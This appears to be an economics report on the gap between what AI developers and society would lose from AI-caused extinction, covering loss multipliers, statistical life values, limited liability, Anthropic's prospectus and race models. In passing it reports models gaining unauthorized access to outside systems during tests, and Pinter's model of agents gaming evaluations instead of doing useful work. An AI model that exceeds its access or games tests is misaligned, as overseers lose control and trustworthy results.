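# How much more society would lose than AI developers if AI caused human extinction

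## Private loss, social loss and the ratio between them

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most intellectual work, and many researchers in the field take seriously the possibility that such a system would escape human control and kill everyone. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), which is on the Australian Treasury's website. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

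If an AI system caused human extinction, everyone would die, including the staff and investors of the company that built it, and there would be no later generations. The company would also lose its capital. The rest of humanity would bear nearly all of the loss from the company's decision. The ratio of the total loss to the company's share depends on whose losses count and on the unit of measurement.

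*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a person who can either deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one, and calling the project off would badly damage their career. They value the future of humanity a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore counts for less than a tenth of their career, so they deploy. Katja Grace, the main author, concludes that because most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, anyone who gambles with humanity for private gain will take more risk than is good for society.

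An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker, such as the harm factory smoke does to neighbors. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI firms, which collect the gains from frontier development but leave the costs of catastrophic risk out of their decisions on release and scaling. The private loss is what the developer, its staff and its investors would lose, in money or in their own lives. The social loss is the total loss to everyone counted, including the developer. The multiplier is the social loss divided by the private loss, with both in the same unit.

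The private loss is above zero. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that severe enough failures can harm decision-makers and the people they love. He compares AI developers to a team making a doomsday virus, where every member has a strong reason to keep it from getting out. It is unclear how much of society's total loss that reason reflects.

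Leigh expresses the economist's answer as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort that goes into lowering the risk, such as safety research, testing or a delayed release. MSB, the marginal social benefit, is what everyone together gains from a little more of that effort, and MPB, the marginal private benefit, is what the party making the effort gains. A company that spends another million dollars on testing pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the protection, so it stops testing sooner than the world would want. Leigh gives several reasons for the gap. Survival is a global public good, and each country can hope that others will pay for it. Capability brings profit or strategic advantage, while much of the gain from safety work goes to rivals. Future people cannot vote, sue or buy insurance, though this last reason carries weight only for those who think future people matter morally.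 The inequality gives only the direction of the error, and the multiplier is an attempt to estimate its size.

### The value of a statistical life

Comparing a company's capital with human lives requires expressing lives in dollars. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $10,000 to eliminate it. The VSL is $10,000 divided by 0.001, or $10 million. This is also the total the group would pay to prevent, on average, one death. The OECD describes this method and another that divides the compensation people would demand for bearing a higher risk than normal by the increase in risk.

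The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) recommends a central value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. This figure is based on 26 estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991, most of which infer the value from the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs. The estimates range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, and the agency acknowledges that the studies are old and may not reflect current attitudes to risk. According to Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, readers sometimes mistake the VSL for the worth of a particular person, when it is the sum of the values that people place on small reductions in risk. The EPA also says that it does not put a dollar value on individual lives.

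The method works reasonably well for a small chance of extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies it with a value of $10 million per life, which implies that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000, but it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life. The method works less well as the risk grows, because few people could pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk, however much they value their lives.

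The value to place on a life is disputed when the risk is very small. The judge Richard Posner, weighing the chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet, used only $50,000 per life because the risk was so small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the same danger, objects that the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it, and returns to a standard figure of $5 million. If a tiny risk does lower the value per life, it lowers it for the developer's staff as well as for everyone else, so a multiplier that compares lives with lives does not change. But a multiplier that compares lives with the company's capital would fall a hundredfold if the value per life were $50,000 instead of $5 million.

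### Splitting the multiplier in two

The social loss has two parts, what people now alive would lose and the value of the future lives that would never happen. Call the first N and the second F, and call the private loss P. The multiplier is then (N + F) ÷ P. Taking N outside the bracket turns this into (N ÷ P) × (1 + F ÷ N), or in words:

**Multiplier = (present people's loss ÷ private loss) × (1 + future-to-present ratio)**

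The future-to-present ratio is the value of the future lives lost divided by the value of what people now alive would lose. If the ratio is zero, the second factor equals one and only present people count. The split lets someone settle the first factor with population figures and company accounts while leaving the second open. The second depends on how long humanity would last and on whether lives that never begin are a loss at all.

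Jones's model similarly starts with the value of present people's remaining lives and adds a separate term for future generations. In the one case where that term is above zero, he assumes a future population the size of today's and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since a newborn has a whole life ahead. That makes the future-to-present ratio 2 and triples the total. Jones regards this as quite limited altruism. *The Black Hole Case* has an older version of the same accounting. It first multiplies $5 million by the world's population, which was then about six billion, to get $30 quadrillion. To include future lives, it values each year of life at $129,000 and multiplies that by the population and by the number of years the Earth has left. A single century of six billion people is then worth about $77 quadrillion, so the choice of time span soon affects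 the total more than anything else does.

Whether F belongs in the sum depends on a disagreement in ethics that Leigh takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist. On this view, extinction destroys the value of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed, so the future-to-present ratio may be very large.

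On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but nobody loses anything by never being born, so the ratio is close to zero.

### Why the probability of extinction drops out

The multiplier does not depend on the probability of extinction from AI, which nobody knows, as long as the developer and society agree on it. If the probability is p, the developer expects to lose p × P and society expects to lose p × (N + F). Dividing society's expected loss by the developer's cancels p, so the ratio is the same whether p is one in ten or one in a million. If extra testing lowers p slightly, the social benefit of the testing equals the private benefit times the multiplier, which quantifies Leigh's inequality.

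The probability of extinction affects the comparison when the developer misjudges it. Suppose the developer puts the risk at 1% and the true figure is 10%. The losses from extinction are unchanged, so the multiplier is too. But the developer underestimates its own expected loss by a factor of ten, so the ratio of society's expected loss to that underestimate is ten times the multiplier. In general, the extra factor is the true probability divided by the developer's estimate of it. Leigh worries that policymakers could make a similar error. Insurers can price house fires from long records, but estimates of extinction risk rest on sparse evidence and expert judgement and may be too low.

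Fear of extinction can push a developer to deploy if it thinks its own system is safer than a rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy, each of whom would suffer a ruin cost D if the winner's system failed. If a player gives its own system a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's 90%, letting the rival go first raises that player's expected ruin cost by 5% of D, so a larger D gives it a stronger reason to hurry. AI Impacts makes a related point about developers who expect others to take the same risk regardless. Holding back then does little to reduce the expected loss, for the developer or for anyone else, because the multiplier is as large as before but applies to a small change in the probability of extinction.

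Tan also describes a "cancellation effect", which is different from the arithmetic above. In his model, each player suffers D whether it leads or follows, so D doesn't affect its choice between the two. A social planner in the same model counts D twice, once per player, and would wait longer than even a player who fully counted its own ruin. In this report's terms, that is a multiplier of 2, which is so low only because the model includes nobody except the racers.

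### A count in lives

The simplest multiplier that includes the rest of humanity counts only lives, not money. If a developer has 5,000 staff in a world of 8.2 billion people, and its private loss is the lives of those staff, then the world would lose 1.64 million lives for every life the developer would lose (8.2 billion ÷ 5,000), not counting future lives.

A staff of 5,000 is realistic. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to grow to about 8,000. The multiplier would be about 1.8 million with 4,500 employees and about 1 million with 8,000. Using Jones's future-to-present ratio of 2 would triple the multiplier for 5,000 employees to about 4.9 million.

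To illustrate Leigh's inequality with these numbers, suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. On average, it would save one-twentieth of a life among the company's staff and 82,000 lives worldwide. A company that weighed only its own people's survival would find the measure hard to justify if it cost much.

### Money, double counting and the absolute gap

Converting the same example into dollars doesn't change the multiplier if every life has the same value, because the VSL cancels out. The multiplier falls if the staff are richer than the average person, since richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk. If the staff's VSL is five times the world average, it falls from 1.64 million to 328,000. Counting the developer's capital as the private loss, by using the company's market value in place of the 5,000 lives, gives yet another figure, so a multiplier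 means little unless its unit is known.

The value of an investor's life already includes what their money would have bought, so their portfolio should not be added to it when calculating their loss from extinction. In Jones's model, the value of remaining life is the discounted sum of the satisfaction a person would get from future consumption, and an investor's shares are a claim on that consumption. If an investor has $20 million in shares and the VSL method values their life at $30 million, the loss is $30 million. Adding the shares to make $50 million would count part of it twice. An estate would normally matter to the heirs, but extinction leaves no heirs. Adding the world's lost output to the full value of its lost lives would cause the same double counting in the social loss.

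The multiplier also differs from the absolute gap, which is the social loss minus the private loss. A start-up with ten staff has a multiplier of 820 million, and a company with 8,000 staff has one of about a million. The gap is about 8.2 billion lives for both. The start-up's multiplier is larger because it has fewer staff, and the extinction it might cause would be no worse.

Unlike the ratio, the expected gap depends on the probability of extinction. It is about 82 million lives at a 1% chance and about 8,200 at a one-in-a-million chance. To make a developer face the full expected loss from its decision, a regulator would have to charge it for the expected gap, which requires an estimate of the risk.

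## What a developer and its investors would lose

A developer's private financial loss starts with the value of the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which the company set on November 18. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) gives a lower figure of about $1.4 trillion at the offer price, probably because the $1.5 trillion includes employees' stock options and restricted shares.

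The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. The last valuation the company confirmed is $852 billion, from a funding round that closed on March 31, 2026. All newer figures come from unnamed sources. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) relays a later Bloomberg report that the company had received about $11 billion by November 6. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from OpenAI about the round.

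These values change quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026), so its value roughly doubled in six months, and any multiplier that uses the company's value as the private loss roughly halved.

Market value is also much larger than the money investors have put in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised before the share sale, of which Anthropic still had $131 billion. The sale raised about $79 billion more, so investors have put in some $220 billion for a company worth nine times as much. Market value is the better measure of the private loss because a shareholder who accepts a risk to the company is risking what the shares would sell for today.

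### Limited liability

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. Anyone the company harms has a claim against the company, which pays from its own assets and any insurance. If the claims exceed those assets, the company goes bankrupt and the claimants divide what is left. They cannot normally make the shareholders pay the rest from their personal assets. Courts make exceptions, for instance when owners use a company as a front for fraud, but an ordinary holder of listed shares can lose only the value of the shares.

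Suppose a company has a net worth of $1 trillion and the courts make it pay for all the harm it causes until its money runs out. The table shows three disasters of different sizes, in trillions of dollars.

| Total harm | Shareholders lose | Others bear | Harm ÷ shareholders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 |

The company's shareholders bear the full cost of any harm up to $1 trillion, at which point they have lost their whole investment. A safeguard that cut the worst disaster's damage from $100 trillion to $2 trillion would save other people $98 trillion without reducing the shareholders' losses.

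The same cap also distorts decisions about harms that might not happen. If there is a 1% chance of the $100 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $10 billion. If the company could remove the risk entirely for $20 billion, the expected benefit to the world would be fifty times the cost, but the shareholders would be $10 billion worse off on average.

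Victims would probably recover less than the table implies, even though shareholders would lose their whole stake. Much of an AI developer's market value consists of expected future profits, which would shrink or vanish after a disaster. Other creditors would also claim payment. Anews reports that Anthropic has made about $895.4 billion in commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year.

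Legal liability adds nothing to the private loss, because extinction would leave no one to bring a claim and no court to hear it. The shareholders' $1 trillion loss comes entirely from the company ceasing to exist.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, called a Form S-1, that describes the risks to buyers. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, according to The Paypers.

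Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said that misaligned systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned in the filing that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and apply matching safety measures.

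Insurance could, in principle, make a company pay for some of the harm that exceeds its net worth. An insurer that had to pay for a $100 trillion disaster would charge a premium that rose with the risk, which the company could lower by being more careful. But Anthropic said that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the company may be unable to get cover for certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

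Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that amounts to less than 0.1% of the company's market value (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's IPO filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit, though in practice the company's assets limit what it can pay.

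Commentators disagree about how candid Anthropic's filing is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The length of the warnings doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, but the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400.

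A prospectus is also the wrong source for an estimate of the social loss, because it is written to inform buyers about risks to their investment. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the warning that Anthropic's brand, business, financial condition and results could suffer if it fails to manage AI safety risks. This warning covers only the private loss, not what everyone else stands to lose.

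### Founders, employees and diversified investors

Shareholders can together lose no more through their shares than the company is worth. The people who decide how much risk to take may own only a small part of it. At Anthropic, a company belonging to the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Those votes don't entitle the founders to half the company's value. A founder with a hypothetical 1% stake in a $2 trillion company would have $20 billion to lose.

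Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the entire fortune of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was $3.1 billion on November 7. Even if all of that were in OpenAI, it would be about 0.25% of the company's reported value of $1.25 trillion. A multiplier based on his money alone would therefore be about 400 times as large as one based on the company's value.

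Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the company's board. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they have no financial reason either to avoid a disaster or to hurry.

Employees with shares differ from outside investors because their pay and much of their savings may depend on one company. Suppose an employee has $3 million in the company's shares and $1 million elsewhere. If the company went bankrupt, they would lose $3 million and their job. In an extinction, they would lose all $4 million, which is only a third more than the value of their shares.

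The gap between the losses from bankruptcy and from extinction is much larger for a diversified investor. Someone with $1 million spread across many companies, including 2% in the developer, would lose $20,000 if the developer went bankrupt. Extinction would also destroy the value of the other 98%, so the investor would lose the full $1 million, fifty times as much. A calculation that counts only the stake in the developer therefore understates this investor's private loss from extinction.

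The world's investors together can lose no more than the wealth they own. The world's households own about $500 trillion in homes, savings, shares and other assets, after subtracting debts, which is 250 times Anthropic's value of $2 trillion. This limit covers only financial losses, not the value of people's lives, which for most of humanity is far greater than the value of anything they own.

Diversified investors thus have a financial reason to want AI developers to be careful, but they have little power to act on it. Selling the developer's shares would not protect them, because extinction would also wipe out whatever they bought instead. An investor would lose everything whether they held Anthropic or a supermarket chain, so the risk gives them little reason to prefer one to the other. A developer's high share price is therefore poor evidence that investors think the risk is low. Voting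 would not help either, because Anthropic's public shares carry one vote each and the founders hold a majority of the votes.

### Pinter's model of investors and common risk

Even investors who fully understood the danger could put too much money into AI. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, uses a theoretical model to explain why in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. Its objective combines the firm's profit with a score for the unauthorized task.

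The more capacity the agents divert, the likelier a common loss that hits every firm. Its probability is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is the total capacity diverted and ξ is the sensitivity of the risk to diversion. If the loss happens, people keep only a fraction ρ of the economy's output. In one of Pinter's illustrations ρ is 0.01, so the loss destroys 99% of output, and ξ is 5. With one unit of capacity in total, the economy can settle at a diversion level of about 0.03, 0.35 or 0.87. The formula puts the probability of the loss at roughly 14%, 83% and 99% respectively. Pinter chose these numbers to show how the model works, and they are not forecasts.

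When the agents divert more from useful work to the unauthorized task, firms have less useful AI and hire fewer workers at the going wage. Wages then fall, which makes the remaining useful AI more profitable and gives the agents a reason to return to useful work. But when the common loss becomes more likely, the agents have a reason to divert more, because their expected profit from useful work falls while their score for the unauthorized task stays the same.

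Investors in the model price their exposure to the common loss but take its probability as given. Each one is too small to change q by buying or selling, so each treats it as a fact about the world. The value today of one unit of future dividends comes out as

V = β × c₁ ÷ Y

where β measures how much people value the future relative to the present, c₁ is what they consume today and Y is future output before any loss. Neither q nor ρ appears in the formula. If the loss destroys 99% of output, a dividend pays only a hundredth of its normal amount. But the model assumes that people with a hundredth of their normal consumption value an extra dollar a hundred times as much, and the two effects cancel. For a given level of output, then, an investor can price the danger correctly and still have no reason to invest less.

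Pinter divides the resulting gap between the private and social return into three effects, all of which an investor deciding alone ignores. The first is a price effect. When every firm adds AI capacity, wages rise, useful AI becomes less profitable and the agents divert more. The second is an incentive effect. The higher risk of a common loss makes useful work less attractive, which leads to still more diversion. The third is the direct effect of that diversion on the probability that everyone loses most of their income.

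In a one-sector economy, all three effects make investment too high if some diversion already occurs and the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. In Pinter's numerical example, firms install one unit of capacity. The last bit of capacity costs 0.200 per unit but benefits society by only 0.141. The best level for society is about 0.86 units.

The 14% excess in Pinter's model and the earlier multiplier of 1.64 million, which counts lives for a developer with 5,000 staff, measure different things. In the model, the same households own the firms, do the work and suffer the common loss, so there are no outsiders to harm. The excess arises only because each investor ignores its own small effect on wages and risk. A real developer's shareholders can make that mistake too, and most of the people they put at risk own no shares in the company.

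The result can reverse when the economy has two sectors. Suppose one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and the final product needs both. More AI capacity in the device sector produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful software work then pays better, so software agents divert less. If that reduction outweighs any extra diversion in the device sector, the risk of a common loss falls, and investors may be putting too little into devices.

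Pinter gives an example in which the agents in one sector divert about 61% of their capacity and those in the other divert only 0.25%. Adding capacity in the second sector lowers total diversion and raises welfare. A charge on AI capacity can therefore help in one sector and do harm in the other. The effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other, since scarcity then barely raises the price.

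In an extension of the model, firms can spend on safety by paying for verification, which weakens their agents' incentive to divert. If all firms spend more on verification without changing their AI capacity, wages rise and useful AI becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare.

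The model has an important limit when applied to extinction, because its common loss is a share of output and everyone survives it. Extinction would mean setting ρ to zero, which the model rules out. Welfare depends on the logarithm of ρ, which falls without limit as ρ approaches zero, so any probability of extinction above zero would make the expected loss infinite. In another extension, which covers many periods, people respond to a common loss by gradually saving enough to rebuild their AI capacity.

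## The view that developers' own deaths are restraint enough

On this view, AI developers need no further reason to be careful, because they already face the largest penalty a person can face. An AI system that killed everyone would kill the executives who deployed it, their children and everyone else they care about. No fortune could compensate the executives, because they would not be alive to spend it, and no court could impose a worse punishment. Limited liability, which protects shareholders' homes and savings from the company's creditors, would not protect them from extinction.

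Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, held a version of this view in 2019. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he thought the institutions developing AI would probably be careful, since extinction would be "just as bad for them as for everyone else". He also expected AI to improve gradually and to fail in smaller ways before it could fail fatally, giving developers time to find and fix the faults. He estimated a very roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without extra effort from people who focus on long-run risks.

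People often ask Sam Altman, who has a young son, whether fatherhood makes him feel more responsible for not destroying the world. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her...*, he answered, "My highest order bit is to not destroy the world with AI." In an earlier interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said he had really wanted to get it right before he had a child, too. If so, his son's birth added little to a motive he already had.

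The heads of the leading companies know about the danger. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman and Emad Mostaque, who then ran Inflection AI and Stability AI respectively. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, according to IT Brew (2023). The signatures are evidence that these men took the risk of extinction, and therefore of their own deaths, seriously. That risk did not stop their companies from developing AI, though it may have made them more careful.

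### One life among 8.2 billion

An executive who dies loses everything, but the world loses one of its 8.2 billion lives. If the executive cares about nobody else, society would therefore lose 8.2 billion times as many lives as the executive would in an extinction. If the executive values 100 lives equally, including their own, this multiplier falls to 82 million. If a company's 5,000 staff each value 20 other people as much as themselves, with no overlap, the staff and their loved ones total 105,000 people, and the multiplier is about 78,000.

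Even slight concern for strangers could restrain developers more than love of family does. Suppose an executive values each stranger's life at a millionth of their own. The world's 8.2 billion people would together matter 8,200 times as much to the executive as the executive's own life, and fear of death would be a tiny part of their reason to be careful. But people's concern rarely grows in proportion to the number of victims, so the true figure may be much lower.

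People can make good decisions even when others would lose far more than they would from a bad one. A pilot with 199 passengers is only one of the 200 people on board, yet passengers reasonably rely on the pilot's wish to get home. The pilot gains almost nothing by flying recklessly and can avoid most dangers with little effort. Fear of death would restrain an AI developer just as well if safety measures took little money or effort and skipping them brought little reward.

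Suppose an executive values their own life and their family's at $1 billion, and a safety test would cost them $1 million by delaying a share sale. If the test cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it is worth $10 million to them, so they run it. If it cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, it is worth only $100,000 to them, so they skip it, even though it would save 820,000 lives on average, at a cost of about $1.20 each. Fear of death is enough to secure cheap repairs of obvious faults, the kind Shah had in mind, but not expensive measures that remove a small remaining risk.

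### A career against a 1% risk

Katja Grace's example from the start, in which a person deploys a model despite a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one, is about how much people value humanity's future, but it applies equally well to how much they value their own lives. If calling off the project would end a career, someone facing a 1% risk should stop only if they value what extinction would take from them more than 100 times as much as that career. At a 10% risk, the threshold is ten times. Many people who love their families and want to live would not value what they'd lose at 100 times their career.

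Jones's figure of $100,000 for a 1% risk of death supports the same conclusion. Researchers at OpenAI earn six- to seven-figure salaries, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A researcher who earns $1 million a year and would otherwise earn $300,000 makes enough extra money to offset that risk within two months. Richer people place a higher value on their lives, but they often also have more to gain.

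Grace also wrote for AI Impacts in 2022 that in many scenarios extinction would come decades after the decisions that caused it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, a loss 20 years away counts for 0.3% as much as the same loss today. At the 5% rate common in models of whole economies, it counts for 38%. Developers who expect dangerous systems within a few years would discount their own deaths much less.

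Customers face an even weaker restraint. Grace imagines someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human one for $10,000. The customer believes that the AI has bad motives and that handing resources to such systems is slowly disempowering humanity, and cares about this. But one purchase adds very little to the problem, and hiring the human costs $9,900 more.

A developer who expects a rival to go ahead anyway will also see less point in holding back. Suppose only one company will deploy, the risk is 1% whichever company does, and the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival would step in. Holding back then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%. To give up a career for that reduction, a person would have to value their life and family 1,000 times as much as their career, instead of 100 times. Grace points out that if everyone reasons this way, even people who would have refused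 if the decision were theirs alone have reason to deploy.

Some people in the industry do talk this way. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized it was happening with or without him, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant". The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that developers are scared of what they are building and would like something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anything can. He said they keep going partly for the money and partly because they think "if we don't do it, somebody else will", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

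In July 2026 Amodei signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asks for a joint slowdown. OpenAI's corporate account appeared to endorse it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. If their leaders' fear of death already kept AI companies to a safe speed, the companies would have little need for such an agreement.

### How long to wait for a safer system

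Survival is another reason to accept some risk, besides money and careers. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity while it waits to build a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, and a safe system of this kind might prevent both. A simple model gives the acceptable risk for someone who cares only about survival, which is the highest probability of extinction at which they would still go ahead.

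Let λ be the yearly background risk of extinction from everything except AI. A developer can build the system in any year. If it is safe, humanity is secure for good, and if it is unsafe, everyone dies. The risk that it is unsafe, q, falls at a rate of δ per year as safety research advances. Humanity's chance of surviving until year t is e^(−λt), so the chance that deploying in that year ends well is

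e^(−λt) × (1 − q)

Waiting a little longer lowers the AI risk at a rate of δq. It also exposes humanity to the background risk, which makes a difference only if the system would have been safe, so the cost of waiting is λ(1 − q). Waiting is worthwhile as long as δq is larger than λ(1 − q). The two are equal when

**q = λ ÷ (λ + δ)**

The acceptable risk is λ ÷ (λ + δ). If λ is 0.1% and δ is 10%, this is 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or about 1%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait until the AI risk falls to that level and then deploy.

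A self-interested actor faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole, because a person can die or a government can be destroyed while humanity survives. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own λ at 1%. Its acceptable risk is then 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. An individual's ordinary risk of death would also count to the extent that AI could lengthen lives.

With δ at 10%, the AI risk takes about 22 years to fall from 9% to 1%, so the self-interested actor deploys 22 years sooner than the patient one. If the AI risk starts at 50%, humanity's overall chance of survival is about 95% under the patient policy and 89% under the self-interested one. Among 8.2 billion people, that difference is about 480 million lives on average.

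Still, self-interest raises the acceptable risk only ninefold here, far less than the multiplier in lives, which runs into the millions or billions. The actor is weighing one chance of survival against another, so the number of other people at risk appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Fear of death is most effective as a restraint in this model, because the actor has no career, fortune or prize to gain.

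The result also depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk. If δ is only 2%, the acceptable risk is about 5% for humanity and 33% for the self-interested actor. A new safety technique can also bring deployment forward. Suppose it cuts the AI risk from 12% to 8%. The actor, who would have waited about three years for the risk to fall to 9%, now deploys at once. Without regulation, the actor therefore takes a risk of 8% instead of 9%. But the technique could do harm if regulators would have used those three years to make everyone wait until the risk fell to 1%.

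### Tan's race between two players

Tan's model removes the option of waiting together. Its two players are states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all the intellectual work people can. The winner takes a prize worth V and pays a cost I to deploy. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whichever of them deployed it. In the basic case the loser gets none of the prize, so the payoffs are

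Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves πV − I. The catastrophe term cancels because it appears in both payoffs, which is the algebra behind Tan's "cancellation effect". A player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I ÷ π, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 10, the system has a 90% chance of being safe and D is 1,000. The leader expects to lose 65 and the follower 100, so each player would rather lead. If D rises to 10,000, the expected losses rise to 965 and 1,000, but leading is still better by 35.

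A player who compared deploying with a world in which nobody deploys would wait until the prize was worth about 122. In the race, it deploys once the prize is worth about 11. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because each player there deploys even though it expects to lose by it. A larger catastrophe (a higher D) widens the region by raising the top of the range and leaving the bottom unchanged.

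Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the more the state gains by holding back. Tan's follower can hold back and still die if the leader's system fails, so fear of death deters it less.

This conclusion holds only if the rival is almost certain to deploy. Suppose if one player held back, the other would deploy only with some probability. With D at 1,000, leading is better only if that probability is above 65%. With D at 10,000, it must be above 96.5%. A larger catastrophe therefore restrains the players unless each is nearly sure the other will deploy. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing.

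The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. If the follower kept 40% of it in the example, a player who went first would expect to gain an extra 18% of the prize, worth 9, but lose 10, so neither would want to go first. If the players split the prize evenly, neither would start the race, however large the prize.

Tan also assumes that both players lose the same amount. This fits extinction well, since everyone in both countries would die, but would be doubtful for a smaller disaster, in which one country might suffer far more than the other. The assumption that drives the result is therefore most realistic for extinction, where people would expect fear to be the strongest restraint.

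A penalty that fell only on the leader would make the danger affect the decision again. Because nobody could collect after an extinction, Tan proposes that a developer post money before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. He calculates that the penalty must be 2D, or 2,000 in the example, to match what a social planner would want. He concedes that no company or state could post the full cost of global ruin. But his formula charges the penalty only if the system proves unsafe, while the forfeit he describes applies whether or not it does. A forfeit that applied either way would need to be only 200.

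Tan's planner counts D once per player, which gives a multiplier of 2. That is too low even for governments that value all their citizens equally. Measured in lives, the multiplier would be about 24 for the United States, which has about 340 million people, and about 6 for China, which has 1.4 billion. For two companies with 5,000 staff each, the planner would count 10,000 lives and leave out nearly everyone. The world's population is 820,000 times that number and 1.64 million times the staff of each company, which is the multiplier given earlier.

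### Selfish people, dynasties and planners

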